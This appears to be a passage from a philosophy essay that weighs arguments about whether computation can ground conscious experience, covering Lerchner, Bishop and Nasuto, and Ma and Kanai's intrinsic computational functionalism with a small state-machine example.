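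The fact that people need experience to *describe* something doesn't show that the thing itself depends on experience. Nobody could count the planets without the concept of a planet, and astronomers had to decide whether the word covers Pluto. Once they had decided, the number of planets didn't depend on anyone counting them. To show that computation is different, Lerchner needs to show that the machine has no pattern of causes for people to describe.

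Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches only because a voltage crosses a threshold, never because something hurts. The same could be said of the cook, whose neurons fire because charged particles cross their membranes. He would reply that in her case the physical process itself constitutes the pain, so the pain has whatever effects the process has. An identity computationalist can say this about a computer too, so the argument about voltages doesn't favour either side.

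Bishop and Nasuto support Lerchner's point about symbols with a simpler example, a gate that outputs 5 volts if both of its inputs are at 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the gate computes "and". If 0 volts means "true", the output is true when at least one input is, so the same gate computes "or". Nothing in the gate determines which reading is correct. But no relabelling can change the fact that the output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are.

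### Organisation that needs no mapmaker

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026), the philosopher Shuqin Ma and the neuroscientist Ryota Kanai defend computationalism while agreeing with Lerchner that symbols depend on an observer. One series of voltages could stand for Beethoven's Fifth, the same piece backwards or a list of share prices. They therefore propose that experience can depend on a computation only if it meets two conditions. The computation must stay the same however anyone labels the system's states, and its parts must constrain one another in a way that shows up when someone interferes with them.

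A scientist still has to choose which parts to study and which interventions to try. Ma and Kanai point out that these choices, unlike choices of labels, can turn out to be wrong. A scientist who treats two groups of neurons as connected predicts that stimulating one will affect the other, and an experiment might disprove this, whereas renaming the groups makes no prediction. They admit that a system doesn't choose its own boundaries, so an observer's decisions still play some role. This concession seems harmless for Ana's game, but it matters more for experience, because a brain has stable causal patterns at the level of molecules, neurons and whole regions, and interfering with them won't by itself reveal which level matters to how things feel.

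In a companion paper, Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, show with a small machine how interventions can reveal organisation that outputs hide. It has two stored digits, x and y, and receives an input u at each step:

```
next x = y
next y = 1 if exactly one of x and u is 1, otherwise 0
output = x
```

If x starts at 0 and y at 1, and the inputs are 0, 1 and 0, the outputs are 0, 1, 0, 0. An engineer can hold y at 1 throughout by fixing one component, which changes the outputs to 0, 1, 1, 1. In an unfolded version of the machine, which has a separate component for every step, she would have to fix three. A table of stored answers might have no part that corresponds to y. All three systems give the same outputs when nobody interferes, but they are organised differently, however their parts are labelled.

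Kanai and Ma use the same idea to deal with the rock and Olympia. Warming or cooling the rock doesn't affect its supposed states in the way the rules of the calm-or-wary machine require. With Olympia, they count only components that help produce the machine's present state. The spare copies of Klara do nothing during the run, so Olympia lacks Klara's organisation whether or not someone has jammed them. This avoids the strange result that jamming an idle gear could end an experience.

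However, identifying the idle parts is harder than they suggest. While the cook looks at a red apple, neurons that would respond to a green one may be silent. Their silence presumably matters, because if they fired, other neurons would respond. But the arm in Maudlin's machine also carries on only because no copy of Klara has been triggered, so someone could say that the copies' silence matters in the same way.

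If Kanai and Ma can draw this line, they can prove that any two systems sharing this kind of organisation have the same experience, even if one is a simulation, provided that experience depends only on that organisation. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions and doesn't address the hard problem. The proof holds whether experience consists of the organisation or some further principle connects the two. So their theory helps to establish which program a machine is running, as the game example required, but it doesn't let anyone deduce from the program that something is in pain.

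Bishop and Nasuto reply to this version of computationalism, which they know from Kanai's slogan, "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." They accept that voltages affect other voltages whether or not anyone is watching. But "the right organisation" describes a type of system, and they argue that types are abstract, so somebody still has to decide which systems belong to the type.

This objection also applies to Bishop and Nasuto's own theory. They think consciousness depends on metabolism, the process by which a living thing continually produces and repairs its parts. Metabolism is also a type, with instances in bacteria, oak trees and people. If types need a mapmaker, their theory makes consciousness depend on one. They insist that metabolism is a physical property that scientists can specify and test for. That is a good answer, but Kanai and Ma can say the same about causal organisation.

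Bishop and Nasuto's other objection is stronger. Two systems might have the same pattern of causes and effects although only one has to keep itself alive. They think nothing matters to the other system and that it therefore has no experience. They propose judging whether a system is conscious by asking whether it *is* the relevant physical process or only a model of it, as we distinguish a storm from a weather forecast.

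That test works for storms because we know what a storm is, but we have no such agreement about experience. Kanai and Ma could say that a good enough simulation *is* the relevant process, because that process is a pattern of causes. Bishop and Nasuto are therefore offering a rival theory of what experience depends on, not exposing a confusion in everyone else's. Their theory also requires the idea of a functional zombie to be coherent. On their view, a machine with the cook's whole causal organisation but no metabolism would feel nothing, and they couldn't state this disagreement if the idea were a category error.

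### What each kind of computationalist can say

An analytic computationalist can use the category-error reply as it stands. If "hurts" means being in a state with a certain role, the simulated cook is like Ana's game, and anyone who knew enough about the chip could work out that something hurts. But the reply begs the question against someone who doubts that "hurts" means this. The game gives her no reason to change her mind, since she already agrees that "health" in a game is a word for a role. Sloman, Chrisley and McDermott have done the most to give her a reason, but she can accept nearly everything they say about how a machine would come to describe its own states without giving up her doubt.

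An identity computationalist can't use the category-error reply to show that zombies are incoherent. She accepts that reasoning alone can't reveal the identity, so in her view someone who finds zombies conceivable hasn't misunderstood any words. She can still say he is mistaken about what is possible, but then she needs evidence for the identity. She can't use the game as evidence, because it is convincing only where we can make the deduction she says is unavailable.

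A law computationalist shouldn't use the reply, because she thinks the organisation and the experience are two things. She can say that there are no functional zombies, but she can't accuse someone who believes in them of counting one thing twice.
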